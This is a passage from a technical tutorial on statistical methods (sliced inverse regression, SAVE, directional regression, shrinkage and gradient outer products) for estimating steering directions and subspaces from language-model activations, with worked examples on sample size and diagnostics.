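Curvature also doesn't imply a failure of linearity. Points spread evenly over a sphere satisfy linearity exactly, and in many dimensions they nearly satisfy constant variance as well, although the typical ratio of distances is about 1.11. The parabola, which is also curved, breaks linearity. Raval and colleagues mention earlier work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle. For points spread evenly around a circle, the whitened coordinates satisfy E(Z₂ | Z₁) = 0 but Var(Z₂ | Z₁) = 2 −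 Z₁², so linearity holds and constant variance fails. The measured ratios are therefore evidence against a normal distribution, but they don't show which estimator is affected.

The evidence about clusters is indirect. In the previous section's topic-skewed experiment, the steering vector pointed largely along the topic direction, so topic clearly shifts the average activation. The prompts determine whether this shift produces separate clusters or a smooth spread. A dataset built from two sharply different sources is more likely to produce clusters than ordinary conversation is.

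A few coordinates with very large variance would also undermine the defense. For independent coordinates, Dümbgen and Zerial require each coordinate's share of the total variance to approach zero as the number of coordinates grows. If one of 1,600 coordinates had half the total variance, a random projection would on average get half its variance from that coordinate and take on much of the shape of that coordinate's distribution. Whitening equalizes the variances but doesn't change the shape of each distribution, so a coordinate that jumps between two values will still do so afterward.

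### Diagnostics

Because so few measurements have been published, researchers have to check the conditions on their own datasets. The basic method is to make a scatterplot of the residual coordinates (the part of Z outside the estimated subspace) against the estimated coordinate. A curved trend violates linearity, and a changing spread violates constant variance.

The difficulty is choosing among thousands of residual coordinates. Directions for known nuisances, such as topic or message length, are natural candidates, and so are the leading principal components. Leeb recommends a tool from Li that estimates the direction whose average is the most nonlinear function of the estimated coordinate. SIR's own steps provide one way to compute such a direction:

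1. Estimate the central subspace on half of the data. Let T be the position of each activation along the estimated direction.
2. Sort the same half by T, cut it into about ten slices, and average the residual coordinates in each slice.
3. Find the direction along which these averages differ most, as SIR does with slice means.
4. Plot the residuals along that direction against T, using the other half of the data.

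The same search looks for changing variance if step 2 uses covariances instead of averages and step 3 uses SAVE's matrix. The second half of the data is essential because a plot of the data used for the search would show a pattern in any dataset. With 1,600 coordinates and 100 examples per slice, noise alone gives each slice average a length of about 4, while the real curve in the parabola example is only 1.7 whitened units above its average when X₁ = 2.

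These plots test the conditions at the estimated subspace, which may be the wrong one. In the parabola example, SIR estimates the direction X₂, and the residual coordinate is X₁. By symmetry, X₁ averages zero at every value of X₂, so the wrong estimate passes the linearity check. The error shows only in the spread of X₁, which is wider when X₂ is large. The spread is therefore worth plotting even for SIR, which doesn't require it to be constant.

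Neither check detects the error in the bow tie example. SAVE returns the plane of X₁ and X₂, which contains the central subspace but is larger than it should be. Both checks pass because the remaining coordinates have constant means and variances given that plane. Plotting the behavior over the plane helps here. The firing examples lie outside two parallel boundaries at X₁ = ±0.67, and at any fixed X₁ the value of X₂ makes no difference.

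The lengths of the whitened activations Z provide a quick overall check. With p = 1,600 coordinates, 90% of the values of ‖Z‖²/p lie between 0.94 and 1.06 for normal activations, and between 0.27 and 2.6 for activations from a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom. A wide range means that constant variance fails for most directions, and probably for the central subspace too. The covariance matrix used for whitening should be estimated from other examples, because whitening a small sample with its own covariance makes the lengths artificially similar.

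Skewness and kurtosis, which measure asymmetry and the weight of the tails, are also easy to compute. In *Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Generalized Stein's Lemma*, Tian (2026) uses both to classify a dataset as heavy-tailed or light-tailed before choosing the number of directions. X₂ would stand out in both examples. Its skewness is 1.5 in the parabola, compared with 0 for a normal variable, and its kurtosis is 9 in the bow tie, compared with 3. But a model may spread such a feature over hundreds of coordinates that each look nearly normal, so the statistics are more informative along estimated directions and suspected nuisance directions than along single coordinates. Hall and Li offer simple unbiased estimates of the average departure from normality and linearity, but these estimates average over random directions, so they test the premise of the high-dimensional defense and not the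 central subspace.

### Working within topics

Clusters are the easiest violation to repair if the researcher knows what causes them. Suppose half of the messages are about food and half about travel. Within each topic, X₁ and X₂ are independent normal coordinates with variance 1. Both have mean 2 for food and −2 for travel, and the behavior occurs when X₁ > 0.

Both conditions hold within each topic, but linearity fails in the pooled data. There, X₁ predicts the topic and the topic predicts X₂, so E(X₂ | X₁) follows an S-shaped curve, 2 tanh(2X₁). The whitened mean difference is 31 degrees from the right line, compared with 43 degrees for δ itself. If the topic means are ±1 instead, the curve is gentler and the whitened mean difference is only 7 degrees off, so SIR can evidently work reasonably well under a moderate violation.

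Computing the mean difference separately within each topic gives the right line exactly in both versions, because X₂ then has the same mean whether the behavior fires or not. However, this requires more data. With topic means of ±2, only about 2% of food messages have a negative X₁, so 1,000 food messages would contain about 23 without the behavior. Repeating the scatterplots within each topic can also help explain a curve in the pooled data. If the curve disappears within topics, clusters probably caused it, but a curve that remains, like the parabola, needs a different remedy.

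### Reweighting

Another approach is to weight the examples so that the distribution of the activations X is closer to normal, then run SIR or SAVE with weighted means and covariances. If each weight depends only on X, the distribution of Y given X stays the same, and so does the central subspace, as long as no region gets zero weight.

The ideal weight for each activation is the target normal density divided by the actual density at that point. In high dimensions, such weights concentrate on a few examples. If the activations are already normal with 1,600 independent coordinates of variance 1, and the target is the same except that each variance is 0.9, weighting reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 3,000. Reweighting is realistic for balancing topics or for a handful of coordinates, such as the estimated direction and one or two nuisance coordinates that have a curved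 relationship with it.

### Estimators with weaker conditions on the activations

Several estimators avoid one or both conditions by estimating something that SIR and SAVE assume. Ma and Zhu (2012), in *A Semiparametric Approach to Dimension Reduction*, keep the structure of inverse regression but replace the assumed formulas for the conditional mean and variance with estimates from the data. For a SIR-like method, the idea is to look for a B that satisfies

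E[Y · {X − E(X | BᵀX)}] = 0

The true B always satisfies this equation, because the rest of X is unrelated to Y once BᵀX is known. SIR in effect uses a linear function for E(X | BᵀX). Ma and Zhu fit a flexible curve instead, so their method would recover the parabola and subtract it.

The equation can also have wrong solutions. In the parabola example, the line along X₂ satisfies it because X₁ averages zero at every value of X₂, regardless of the behavior. Dropping the linearity condition therefore doesn't stop SIR from missing symmetric effects. A second-moment version of the equation, closer to SAVE, rules out the X₂ line because X₁² still predicts the behavior after X₂ is known.

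*An RKHS-Based Semiparametric Approach to Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2021) credits Li and Dong with removing the linearity condition, but not the constant variance condition, before Ma and Zhu showed that both were unnecessary. It also reports Ma and Zhu's odd finding that fitting the curves reduces the variance of the estimate even when the conditions hold and the curves are known in advance.

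The practical drawback of these equations is computation. *orthoDr* (2018), which describes a software package for them, calls solving them "not a trivial task" and notes that every solution requires fitting the curves. One later version of the method fixes the top d × d block of B to the identity matrix, so the user has to know in advance which d coordinates can be put first. Hsiao and colleagues avoided this version because its result depends on the order of the coordinates. The software instead keeps the columns of B perpendicular, so the user doesn't have to choose coordinates. In a simulation that Hsiao and colleagues reproduce, the more efficient equations were only modestly better than MAVE, a forward-regression method that doesn't need the linearity condition either.

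Tian's method replaces the linearity condition with knowledge of how the density of the activations changes from place to place. Let s(X) be minus the gradient of the log density, which statisticians call the score function. Under mild conditions, integration by parts gives

E{s(X)Y} = B · E{∇f(BᵀX)}

where f(BᵀX) is the mean of Y given X. The left side can be estimated without knowing B, and the right side lies in the span of B. For normal activations, s(X) = Σ⁻¹(X − E X), and with a yes-or-no response the left side becomes π(1 − π)Σ⁻¹δ. The whitened mean difference is thus the special case of this formula for normal activations, and a better estimate of the score function corrects it for other distributions.

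In both examples above, the corrected formula gives zero because the average slope of a symmetric response is zero. It no longer points along X₂ in the parabola example, but it doesn't recover X₁ either. One response also yields at most one direction. Tian therefore uses several responses and assumes that their average slopes span the whole subspace. Tian also assumes that each response is a smooth function of BᵀX plus independent noise, and that the score function can be estimated. For a language model, the responses could be ratings of each reply for warmth, formality and other qualities.

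Tian's simulations used 100 coordinates, 10 responses and a true dimension of three. A random guess would have an error of about 2.3. With 500 labeled examples, SIR's error was 0.83 for independent normal coordinates and 1.72 for strongly skewed log-normal ones, compared with 0.73 and 1.16 for the best version of Tian's method. The score function doesn't depend on Y, so unlabeled examples can help estimate it, and activations are easy to collect without rating any replies. With 50 labeled log-normal examples, adding 3,500 unlabeled ones reduced the error from 2.09 to 1.99, but with 500 labeled examples it slightly increased the error. Estimating a score function in thousands of coordinates would be considerably harder.

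*FlowSDR* (Dong, Mcalinn and colleagues, 2026) models the response directly and places no shape condition on the activations. It searches for the B under which BᵀX best predicts the whole distribution of Y. It represents that distribution with a normalizing flow, a flexible invertible function that converts Y into a standard normal variable. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible flow, the search maximizes the information that BᵀX carries about Y, and so finds the central subspace. In the parabola example, it would select X₁ over X₂ because X₁ predicts the behavior perfectly. The flow as published requires a continuous response, so a yes-or-no label would need an ordinary classifier on BᵀX instead. The structural dimension must also be known or chosen separately.

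In one simulation with 2,000 examples and 20 coordinates, one direction affected the mean of the response and another affected only its variability, as in the formality example. FlowSDR's error was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.69 for the best of the earlier methods tested. With 5 coordinates, FlowSDR's error was 0.06. But the coordinates were independent and normal, so both conditions held. The simulation therefore shows that the method is accurate, but only the theory supports its robustness to other distributions.

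*Sufficient Dimension Reduction via Inverse Conditional Mean or Variance Independence* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) introduces methods that avoid slicing by comparing pairs of examples according to how similar their responses are. The version based on means still assumes linearity, and the version based on variances assumes both linearity and constant variance. The benefits are robustness to extreme values of Y and the ability to handle several responses together. A researcher with erratic ratings might want these methods, but they wouldn't help with the parabola or the bow tie.

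These simulations all use far fewer dimensions than an activation has. Someone who can run the model can satisfy both conditions more simply by using the random normal vector Δ from the section on datasets as the predictor. In both examples the network ignores X₂, so Δ₂ is independent of the behavior, and SAVE applied to Δ gives the Δ₂ direction an eigenvalue of zero.

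## Sample size, regularization and the number of directions

Whether linearity and constant variance hold determines what an estimator converges to as the sample grows. With a few hundred prompts and thousands of coordinates, sampling noise often matters more. It affects the mean difference least, the whitened mean difference more, and SAVE and DR most.

### Noise in the mean difference

Suppose an activation has p = 4,096 independent coordinates, each with variance 1 within both classes, and the true mean difference δ has length 4. With 500 examples per class, each coordinate of the estimate δ̂ has a sampling variance of 1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004. Summed over 4,096 coordinates, that comes to 16.4, slightly more than the squared length of δ itself. Since the noise is nearly perpendicular to δ, the expected cosine between δ̂ and δ is about

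4 / √(16 + 16.4) = 0.70

With 5,000 examples per class, the noise falls to 1.6 and the cosine rises to 0.95. For other covariances, the total within-class variance replaces 4,096, so a few coordinates with very large variance can account for most of the noise.

The true δ is unknown for a real behavior, but the split-half check described earlier can estimate how accurate the mean difference is. If the mean differences from two halves of the data have cosine r with each other, the mean difference from all the data has a cosine of about √(2r/(1 + r)) with the true δ. In the example, r would be 0.33, which again gives 0.70.

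Noise also lengthens the estimate. The expected length of δ̂ is about 13.4 with 50 examples per class, 5.7 with 500 and 4.2 with 5,000. This probably explains why *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that larger datasets gave smaller raw differences but better steering. It also found that small datasets worked best at low steering strengths, as one would expect of long vectors made mostly of noise.

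Matched pairs can estimate the direction much more accurately than the worked case does. If the differences from two pairs have an average cosine of c, the mean difference over N pairs has a cosine of about √(Nc/(1 + (N − 1)c)) with the true direction. Pairing examples at random in the worked case gives c = 0.002. With c = 0.1, the cosine is 0.92 for 50 pairs and 0.98 for 250 pairs, the default in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

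Some published results fit this pattern. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that 100 examples gave no better accuracy than 50 in three models. It attributes this to highly consistent differences between examples, and suggests that the larger set also included more borderline questions. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (2026), steering vectors for Arabic dialects from 4,000, 6,000 and 12,000 examples were almost collinear at the layers used for steering. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) computed language vectors from 1,000 sentences per language and reports that far fewer would have given a stable direction.

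Comparing a subset with the full sample that contains it exaggerates the stability, though. Even with pure noise, the direction estimated from a third of the data would have a cosine of 0.58 with the direction estimated from all of it. The shared data alone can't explain the near-collinearity, but languages and dialects affect most of the words in a text, and a subtler behavior such as flattery may well need more examples.

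### The cost of whitening

A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has 8.39 million free entries. With 500 examples per class, the pooled within-class estimate has zero variance in at least 3,098 directions, so it has no inverse and the whitened mean difference doesn't exist.

With 10,000 examples, the sample covariance has an inverse, but it is very noisy. In the worked case, whitening with the true covariance leaves the direction of δ unchanged, so any rotation is estimation error. Random matrix theory gives the sine of this rotation as about √(p/n), where n is the total number of examples. For n = 10,000, the rotation is 40 degrees, about as large as the 39-degree error that whitening corrected in the earlier two-coordinate example. Reducing it to 10 degrees would take about 136,000 examples.

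Those examples don't need labels, because Σ is the covariance of all activations together. Running a model on 136,000 unlabeled prompts is usually much less work than rating 136,000 replies. But the prompts should have the same mix of topics and formats as the labeled ones, or whitening will correct for the wrong covariance.

### When SIR is consistent

An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the sample grows. Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015), in *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, let p grow with n and proved that SIR is consistent if and only if p/n goes to zero. The "if" part assumes linearity, light tails, slice means that vary smoothly with the response, and eigenvalues of Σ that stay between two positive constants. The last assumption looks optimistic for activations whose variances differ by a factor of thousands.

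They proved the "only if" part for standard normal predictors and a single relevant direction. If p/n approaches a positive constant, the expected angle between the estimate and the truth stays above some positive value. Their proof treats the covariance as known, so the error doesn't come only from inverting an estimated covariance matrix. The plain mean difference has the same limitation. In the worked case, its cosine with the true direction is 0.70 when p/n is 4.1, whether p is 4,096 or 4 million.

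Collecting more prompts helps because the activation dimension p is fixed for a given model. In practice, the theorem means that sample size should be judged relative to p, since 1,000 prompts are plenty for ten predictors but few for an activation vector.

More directions also require more data. *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression* (Huang, Tian and Lin, 2023) investigates why SIR often fails when the structural dimension d is above 4. It shows that when SIR's smallest nonzero eigenvalue λ_d is very small, no estimator can guarantee an error below a constant times dp/(nλ_d). It also shows that λ_d shrinks exponentially as d grows if the response function is drawn at random from a broad class. The number of examples needed then grows exponentially with d, so SIR is unlikely to find ten reliable directions even with a detailed rating scale.

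### The threshold for second moments

For a fixed number of slices, SAVE and DR are also consistent when p/n goes to zero, because each slice covariance then converges. There appears to be no equally sharp theorem for when p/n stays fixed, but two results on closely related methods suggest that SAVE and DR then fail more abruptly than the mean difference does.

Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions in Gaussian multi-index models*, studied estimators that multiply XXᵀ for each example by a weight depending on Y, average the results and take the leading eigenvector. For normal activations with identity covariance, they found the smallest ratio n/p at which the leading eigenvalue can separate from the noise under any choice of weights. When only X₁ matters, that ratio is

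n/p = 1 / E[(E(X₁² | Y) − 1)²]

In the symmetric example, X₁² averages 1.857 in the class where the behavior occurs and 0.143 in the class where it doesn't. The threshold is then 1/0.735 = 1.36 times p, or about 5,570 examples for p = 4,096. The best weights are 0.46 for the first class and −6.0 for the second, because large values of X₁ are rare in the second class.

SAVE and DR give the two classes equal weight here because both reduce to the difference of the class covariances. For equal weights, the formulas derived in *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models* (Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli, 2025) put the threshold at about 7,000 examples and also give the accuracy above it. The table compares the estimators at p = 4,096, with half the examples in each class, and uses these formulas for its last column.

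| Total examples | Mean difference of length 4 | The same, whitened with the sample covariance | Mean difference, fires when X₁ > 0 | Covariance difference, fires when \|X₁\| > 0.6745 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.70 | does not exist | 0.37 | about 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The entries are expected cosines with the true direction. The last column is optimistic because it assumes the covariance is known. Even so, with 1,000 examples the covariance difference is no better than chance, while the mean difference for a behavior that depends on the same coordinate is already better than chance. The mean difference has no sample-size threshold and improves steadily from the first few examples.

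SAVE is harder to use with graded responses. *Asymptotics for sliced average variance estimation* proves that SAVE, unlike SIR, is inconsistent when the response is continuous and each slice has a fixed number c of examples, even if p is fixed. Squaring a noisy covariance matrix adds a bias, which for standard normal noise is about p/c in every direction. With 100 examples per slice, that is 0.5 for 50 coordinates and 41 for 4,096. Real noise is rarely equal in every direction, so the bias can also change the order of the directions, which an equal bias would not. The paper proposes a correction that removes the bias.

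### Projecting onto principal components

The most direct way to reduce p is to project the activations onto their first k principal components and run the estimator on the resulting k coordinates.

The Marchenko–Pastur law shows the gain. If k coordinates all have true variance 1, the eigenvalues of their sample covariance from n examples spread between (1 − √(k/n))² and (1 + √(k/n))². With 500 examples and 50 components, the range is 0.47 to 1.73. A direction with a true variance of 1.857 would be above this range, and noise raises its sample eigenvalue further. A formula in *Spectral Properties of Elementwise-Transformed Spiked Matrices* (2023) puts that eigenvalue at about 2.07 and the cosine between its eigenvector and the true direction at 0.88. With all 4,096 coordinates, noise alone would produce eigenvalues of up to 14.9 and hide the direction completely.

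Because the projection ignores the response, it can discard the directions that predict it. *On identification in ill-posed linear regression* (Finocchio and Krivobokova, 2026) gives an example with three predictors. The first two each have variance 1, have correlation ρ with each other, and are the only ones that influence the response. The third has variance 2 and is unrelated to the response. When ρ is below 1, the leading component is the third predictor, so keeping only that component loses all information about the response. Something similar could happen in a language model, since Llorente-Saguer's mean differences were nearly perpendicular to the direction in which harmless prompts varied most.

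A small loss in prediction can also come with a large loss of control. Suppose the response in this example is 3X₁ + X₂ plus noise, with ρ = 0.99. Dropping the low-variance direction (1, −1) removes only about 0.1% of the explained variance, because X₁ and X₂ rarely differ by much. But a step along (1, −1) changes the response half as much as an equal step along (1, 1), and a researcher can steer along (1, −1) even though the prompts vary little in that direction.

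Keeping δ̂ as one extra coordinate prevents the projection from removing the mean difference, but the projection can still remove a low-variance direction along which the classes differ only in covariance.

### Shrinking the covariance

Shrinkage keeps all the coordinates and replaces the estimated covariance with a compromise:

(1 − γ)Σ̂_W + γτI

Here Σ̂_W is the sample within-class covariance, τ is the average variance per coordinate and γ is between 0 and 1. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* notes, this is the ridge formula (Σ̂_W + λI)⁻¹δ̂ in another form, with γ = λ/(λ + τ). Any positive γ makes the matrix invertible.

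Shrinkage also limits how far whitening can turn δ. If the variances run from 0.01 to 100 with an average of 1, the largest possible angle falls from 89 degrees without shrinkage to 79 with γ = 0.5 and 58 with γ = 0.9. However, shrinkage also makes the correction incomplete. In the two-coordinate example with correlation 0.8, shrinking Σ halfway to the identity leaves 30 of the original 39 degrees of error.

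Ledoit and Wolf's formula chooses γ from the data to minimize the expected squared error of the covariance estimate. Minimizing this error doesn't necessarily give the best direction, so it makes sense to try a few other values on held-out data. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) applies the formula to each class separately, as does a common software package. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) instead subtracts each class mean, pools the residuals and shrinks once, because the separate version fails with two examples per class. Two examples are equally far from their mean in opposite directions, so each gives the same covariance matrix. The formula then estimates the noise as zero and doesn't shrink. This isn't a concern with hundreds of examples per class, but pooling still uses the data more efficiently if the classes have similar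 covariances.

### Sparse SIR

Sparse methods assume that the response depends on only a few of the original coordinates. Lin and colleagues' method computes how much the slice means vary in each coordinate, keeps the coordinates with the most variation, runs SIR on those and sets the other coefficients to zero. It also assumes that the covariance matrix is sparse. *Sparse Sliced Inverse Regression Via Lasso* (2016) uses a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. Its estimator is consistent under sparsity even if p grows faster than n but more slowly than n².

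SAVE and DR are harder to adapt than SIR because their matrices have p columns per slice instead of one, and the errors in those columns accumulate. Jin and Luo observe that d well-chosen columns can span the central subspace. Their method estimates each column with a penalty, selects a few columns one at a time, and re-estimates only those. It is consistent under sparsity, even when p grows almost exponentially with n.

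The sparsity assumption is hard to justify for activations, because there is no general reason for a behavior to align with a few coordinates of the residual stream. If the worked case's δ is spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, each has a true difference of 0.0625 and a standard error of 0.063, so no screening rule can pick out the right ones. If δ is confined to 16 coordinates, each has a true difference of 1, and screening would raise the cosine from 0.70 to nearly 1. Sparsity is more plausible after a change of coordinates, for instance to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few active features.

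### Choosing the structural dimension

SIR with a binary label can find at most one direction, so the researcher only has to decide whether there is one. For graded responses, and for SAVE and DR, the researcher has to choose the number of directions, d.

Sequential tests start at zero and add one direction at a time. *Minimum Average Deviance Estimation for Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (2016) fits one model with d directions and one with d + 1, and measures how much the extra direction improves the fit. It then draws artificial responses from the smaller model and refits both models to each set, which shows how much improvement to expect from noise alone. If the real improvement is unusually large by comparison, d increases by one and the test is repeated. This requires so many fits that it is practical only after p has been greatly reduced.

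A permutation test, which compares the largest eigenvalue with those from shuffled labels, is simpler. With 1,000 examples and 50 components, shuffling gives a largest SAVE eigenvalue of about 0.19, well below the 0.735 in the symmetric example. This tests only whether d is at least 1. To test for another direction after finding k, one can keep each response with its first k coordinates and shuffle the remaining whitened coordinates among the examples as a block. This assumes the remaining coordinates are independent of the first k, which is true when activations are normally distributed. The shuffling must also preserve the dataset's design, for example by swapping labels only within matched pairs.

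Bootstrap methods ask whether the same subspace comes back when the researcher resamples the examples with replacement. The ladle estimator, which Luo and Li published in 2016, combines this with the eigenvalues. *Determining the Number of Common Functional Factors with Twice Cross-Validation* (2024) explains the idea: eigenvectors are stable when their eigenvalues are far apart and unstable when they are close together, as noise eigenvalues usually are. For each k, the ladle adds two numbers:

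- the instability of the first k directions under resampling
- the size of eigenvalue k + 1, relative to the total

The chosen d is the k with the smallest sum. If k is too small, a large eigenvalue remains, and if k is too large, the subspace includes unstable noise directions.

*Fréchet Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Random Objects* (2020) measures instability as 1 − |det(B̂ᵀB̂*)|, where the columns of B̂ are the original k directions and those of B̂* are the resampled ones. The absolute determinant is the product of the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces. With cosines of 0.95 and 0.9, the instability is 0.15, and adding a pure-noise direction with cosine 0.1 raises it to 0.91. *Sparse Fréchet Sufficient Dimension Reduction with Graphical Structure Among Predictors* (2023) uses 100 resamples. According to *Order Determination for Tensor-valued Observations Using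 Data Augmentation* (2022), the ladle needs no estimate of the noise variance. But it relies on the resampled matrices varying around the estimate much as the estimate varies around the truth, which is hard to defend when p exceeds n.

Jin and Luo use a faster alternative called predictor augmentation. It appends artificial noise coordinates to the data and measures each eigenvector's weight on those coordinates, which is almost zero for genuine directions.

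Held-out prediction measures how much an extra direction adds. For the model that replies cheerfully if a review is positive or the conversation is chatty, always predicting a cheerful reply is right 75% of the time. The best possible classifier is right 87.5% of the time using only the direction (1, 1), and every time using both directions. The classifier has to be flexible enough to use the directions, since a linear one would gain nothing from X₁ in the symmetric example. The final choice of d should also depend on the effects of interventions, which a later section covers.

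### A default procedure

For a binary behavior with around 500 examples per class, a reasonable order of work is:

1. Set aside a fifth of the prompts for testing, keeping matched pairs and replies to the same prompt together.
2. Compute δ̂ and its split-half cosine r. If √(2r/(1 + r)) is below about 0.9, collect more prompts or better-matched pairs before trying anything more complicated.
3. Estimate the covariance from all available activations, including unlabeled ones, and compute a whitened mean difference with shrinkage. Keep the plain δ̂ for comparison.
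4. Project onto about 50 principal components, or a tenth of the smaller class if that is fewer, and add δ̂ as an extra coordinate. Run DR, which handles monotone trends better than SAVE.
5. Shuffle the labels 200 times, recomputing δ̂ each time, and continue only if DR's largest eigenvalue exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. Test further directions with the block shuffle.
6. Drop directions that change a great deal under resampling or add nothing to held-out prediction.

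For a graded response, steps 3 to 6 are the same except that SIR with 5 to 10 slices replaces the whitened mean difference.

The clearest sign of failure is an estimate that depends on arbitrary settings. If doubling the number of components or changing γ slightly turns the leading direction by 40 degrees, the data don't determine that direction. If the chosen d keeps rising with the number of components, some of the directions it counts are probably noise. With 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate even shuffled labels perfectly, so perfect accuracy on the training prompts is not evidence that the estimate is right. If the extra directions predict no better than δ̂ on held-out prompts, either the dataset is too small to reveal them or there are none to find, and δ̂ alone is the better estimate to use.

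## Finding the subspace from gradients and interventions

SIR, SAVE and directional regression use pairs of activations and responses, and they need thousands of pairs when activations have thousands of dimensions. With access to the model, we can also use gradients and interventions. Gradients, computed by backpropagation, measure how fast a score changes with each coordinate of an activation. In an intervention, we change the activation and observe what the model then does.

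### Why gradients lie in the readout subspace

Let F(X, W) be a behavior score as a function of the activation X and the activations W at the other token positions. Suppose F depends on X only through the d combinations BᵀX:

F(X, W) = g(BᵀX, W)

The gradient ∇F lists the rates of change of F along the p coordinates of X. By the chain rule,

∇F = B∇g

where ∇g is a list of d numbers. Every gradient is therefore a linear combination of the columns of B. Since this holds at each activation separately, the distribution of the activations doesn't matter, and the argument needs neither the linearity condition nor the constant variance condition.

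One gradient supplies one direction. The gradient outer product collects the others:

M = E[∇F ∇Fᵀ] = B E[∇g ∇gᵀ] Bᵀ

For a vector v of length 1, vᵀMv is the average of (vᵀ∇F)², the squared rate at which the score changes along v. This average is zero only if the score has zero slope along v at practically every activation in the data. The score is most sensitive, on average, to changes along the leading eigenvectors of M.

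This method finds the correct direction in the parabola example, where both δ and Σ⁻¹δ fail. In that example, a model remarks on unusually formal or casual messages, X₁ tracks formality, and X₂ equals X₁² plus noise but has no effect on the remarks. If we replace the sharp threshold with log-odds of 4(X₁² − 0.45) for a remark, the gradient is (8X₁, 0), so M has eigenvalue 64 along X₁ and 0 along X₂. The gradient at a single message with X₁ ≠ 0 is enough to identify the correct line.

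The squaring matters here because 8X₁ averages to zero. When activations are normally distributed, Σ⁻¹δ is proportional to the average gradient of the behavior's probability, by Tian's formula. It therefore misses directions along which the gradient averages to zero, while M keeps them, much as SAVE does.

Gradients also avoid the confounding through other token positions, because backpropagation to X holds W fixed. In the earlier example with Y = X₁ + 2W + ε, SIR converged to the line along (1, 1.6), but the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere. And gradients can reveal dormant directions, which no estimator can find from observed activations alone.

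### Computing it

1. Choose a differentiable score, such as the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers.
2. Run n prompts through the model and backpropagate from each score to the chosen layer and token position.
3. Stack the n gradients as the rows of a matrix G. The estimate of M is GᵀG/n.
4. Find the eigenvectors of the smaller matrix GGᵀ/n. If a is one of them, with length 1 and eigenvalue ρ > 0, then Gᵀa/√(nρ) is the corresponding eigenvector of GᵀG/n.
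5. Keep the leading d eigenvectors, and repeat the calculation on other prompts to see whether the subspace stays the same.

*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) uses the shortcut in step 4 on image generators. In one experiment, each activation had 327,680 coordinates and there were about 1,200 images. The shortcut used a matrix with about 1.4 million entries instead of the full matrix's 107 billion.

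If the score depends on exactly d directions, the gradients at d prompts are enough to find them, provided those gradients are linearly independent. Real networks depend at least slightly on nearly every direction, so a few hundred prompts are safer. That is still far fewer than the 5,570 or more labeled examples needed to find one symmetric direction from second moments in the last section's calculation.

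The eigenvalues help in choosing d. Engineers who study computer simulations call the span of the leading eigenvectors the active subspace. In *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019) restate the main result about it, that a function of the first r coordinates can approximate the score with a mean squared error of at most a constant times λᵣ₊₁ + … + λₚ, the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. Principal components offer no such bound. Cui and colleagues applied the method to the hidden layers of VGG-19, an image classifier, using its loss as the score. In layers with tens of thousands of neurons, a few dozen directions accounted for 95% of the eigenvalue sum.

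The constant in the bound depends on the distribution of the activations. It is 1 for standard normal activations but can be very large when the activations form well-separated clusters.

### Where gradients mislead

Gradient-based estimation fails worst when the activations form clusters. Suppose they sit near X₁ = 2 or X₁ = −2, and the behavior's log-odds are 5X₁. If the score is the probability of the behavior, its slope is about 0.0002 at either cluster and 1.25 midway between them. The score is saturated wherever there are data, so almost any other influence on it will outweigh X₁ in M. Yet moving an activation from one cluster to the other flips the behavior, and the mean difference gives the direction directly.

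Using the log-odds as the score fixes this example, since their slope is 5 everywhere. It also prevents a few prompts with probabilities near 50% from dominating M. With the probability as the score, a prompt at 50% gets over 60,000 times the weight of a prompt at 0.1%, even if the log-odds are equally sensitive in both. But log-odds don't help if the saturation happens inside the network, for instance in an attention head that already gives nearly all its weight to one token. In that case, one can compute the gradient midway between two paired activations.

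Steering takes much larger steps than gradients describe. The random vector Δ from the section on datasets can be used to check the effect of steps of a realistic size. If Δ is normal with variance s² in every coordinate, the average of Δ times the change in the score, divided by s², equals the average gradient at the shifted activations. This calculation works for any score, but it is noisy, whereas one backward pass gives the local gradient exactly. With 4,096 coordinates, if a linear effect of Δ explains 10% of the variance in the score's changes, the estimate has a cosine of about 0.44 with the true average gradient after 10,000 runs and 0.84 after 100,000.

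Many behaviors have no convenient differentiable score. If a judge rates a whole reply for warmth, nobody can backpropagate through the sampled words. The expected rating does have a gradient, however:

∇E[rating] = E[rating × ∇log p(reply)]

where p(reply) is the probability that the model gives to the sampled reply. The researcher samples replies, has the judge rate them and backpropagates only through log p. These estimates vary a great deal from reply to reply, and squaring them would add the noise to M. Multiplying two estimates from separate replies to the same prompt avoids that bias. A cheaper option is a proxy, such as the probability of words that express the behavior, with the risk that the subspace then controls the words and not the behavior.

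### What the gradients of language models look like

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured gradients in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and let J contain the derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation, one row per possible token. Their sensitivity matrix is

S = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

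Multiplying this out shows that S is also a gradient outer product, where the score is the log-probability of a next token and the average is over the tokens the model might produce. S therefore measures every kind of change in the output, including unwanted ones. It predicted quite accurately how much the next-token distribution changed after steps in random directions.

For a single context, sensitivity was concentrated in a few dozen directions. Shafran and Geva measured this with the effective dimension (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals k if k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Its median ranged from 23 in the Qwen model to 47 in the Llama model, around 1% of the coordinates. It was 8 to 13 in early layers and 37 to 97 in late ones.

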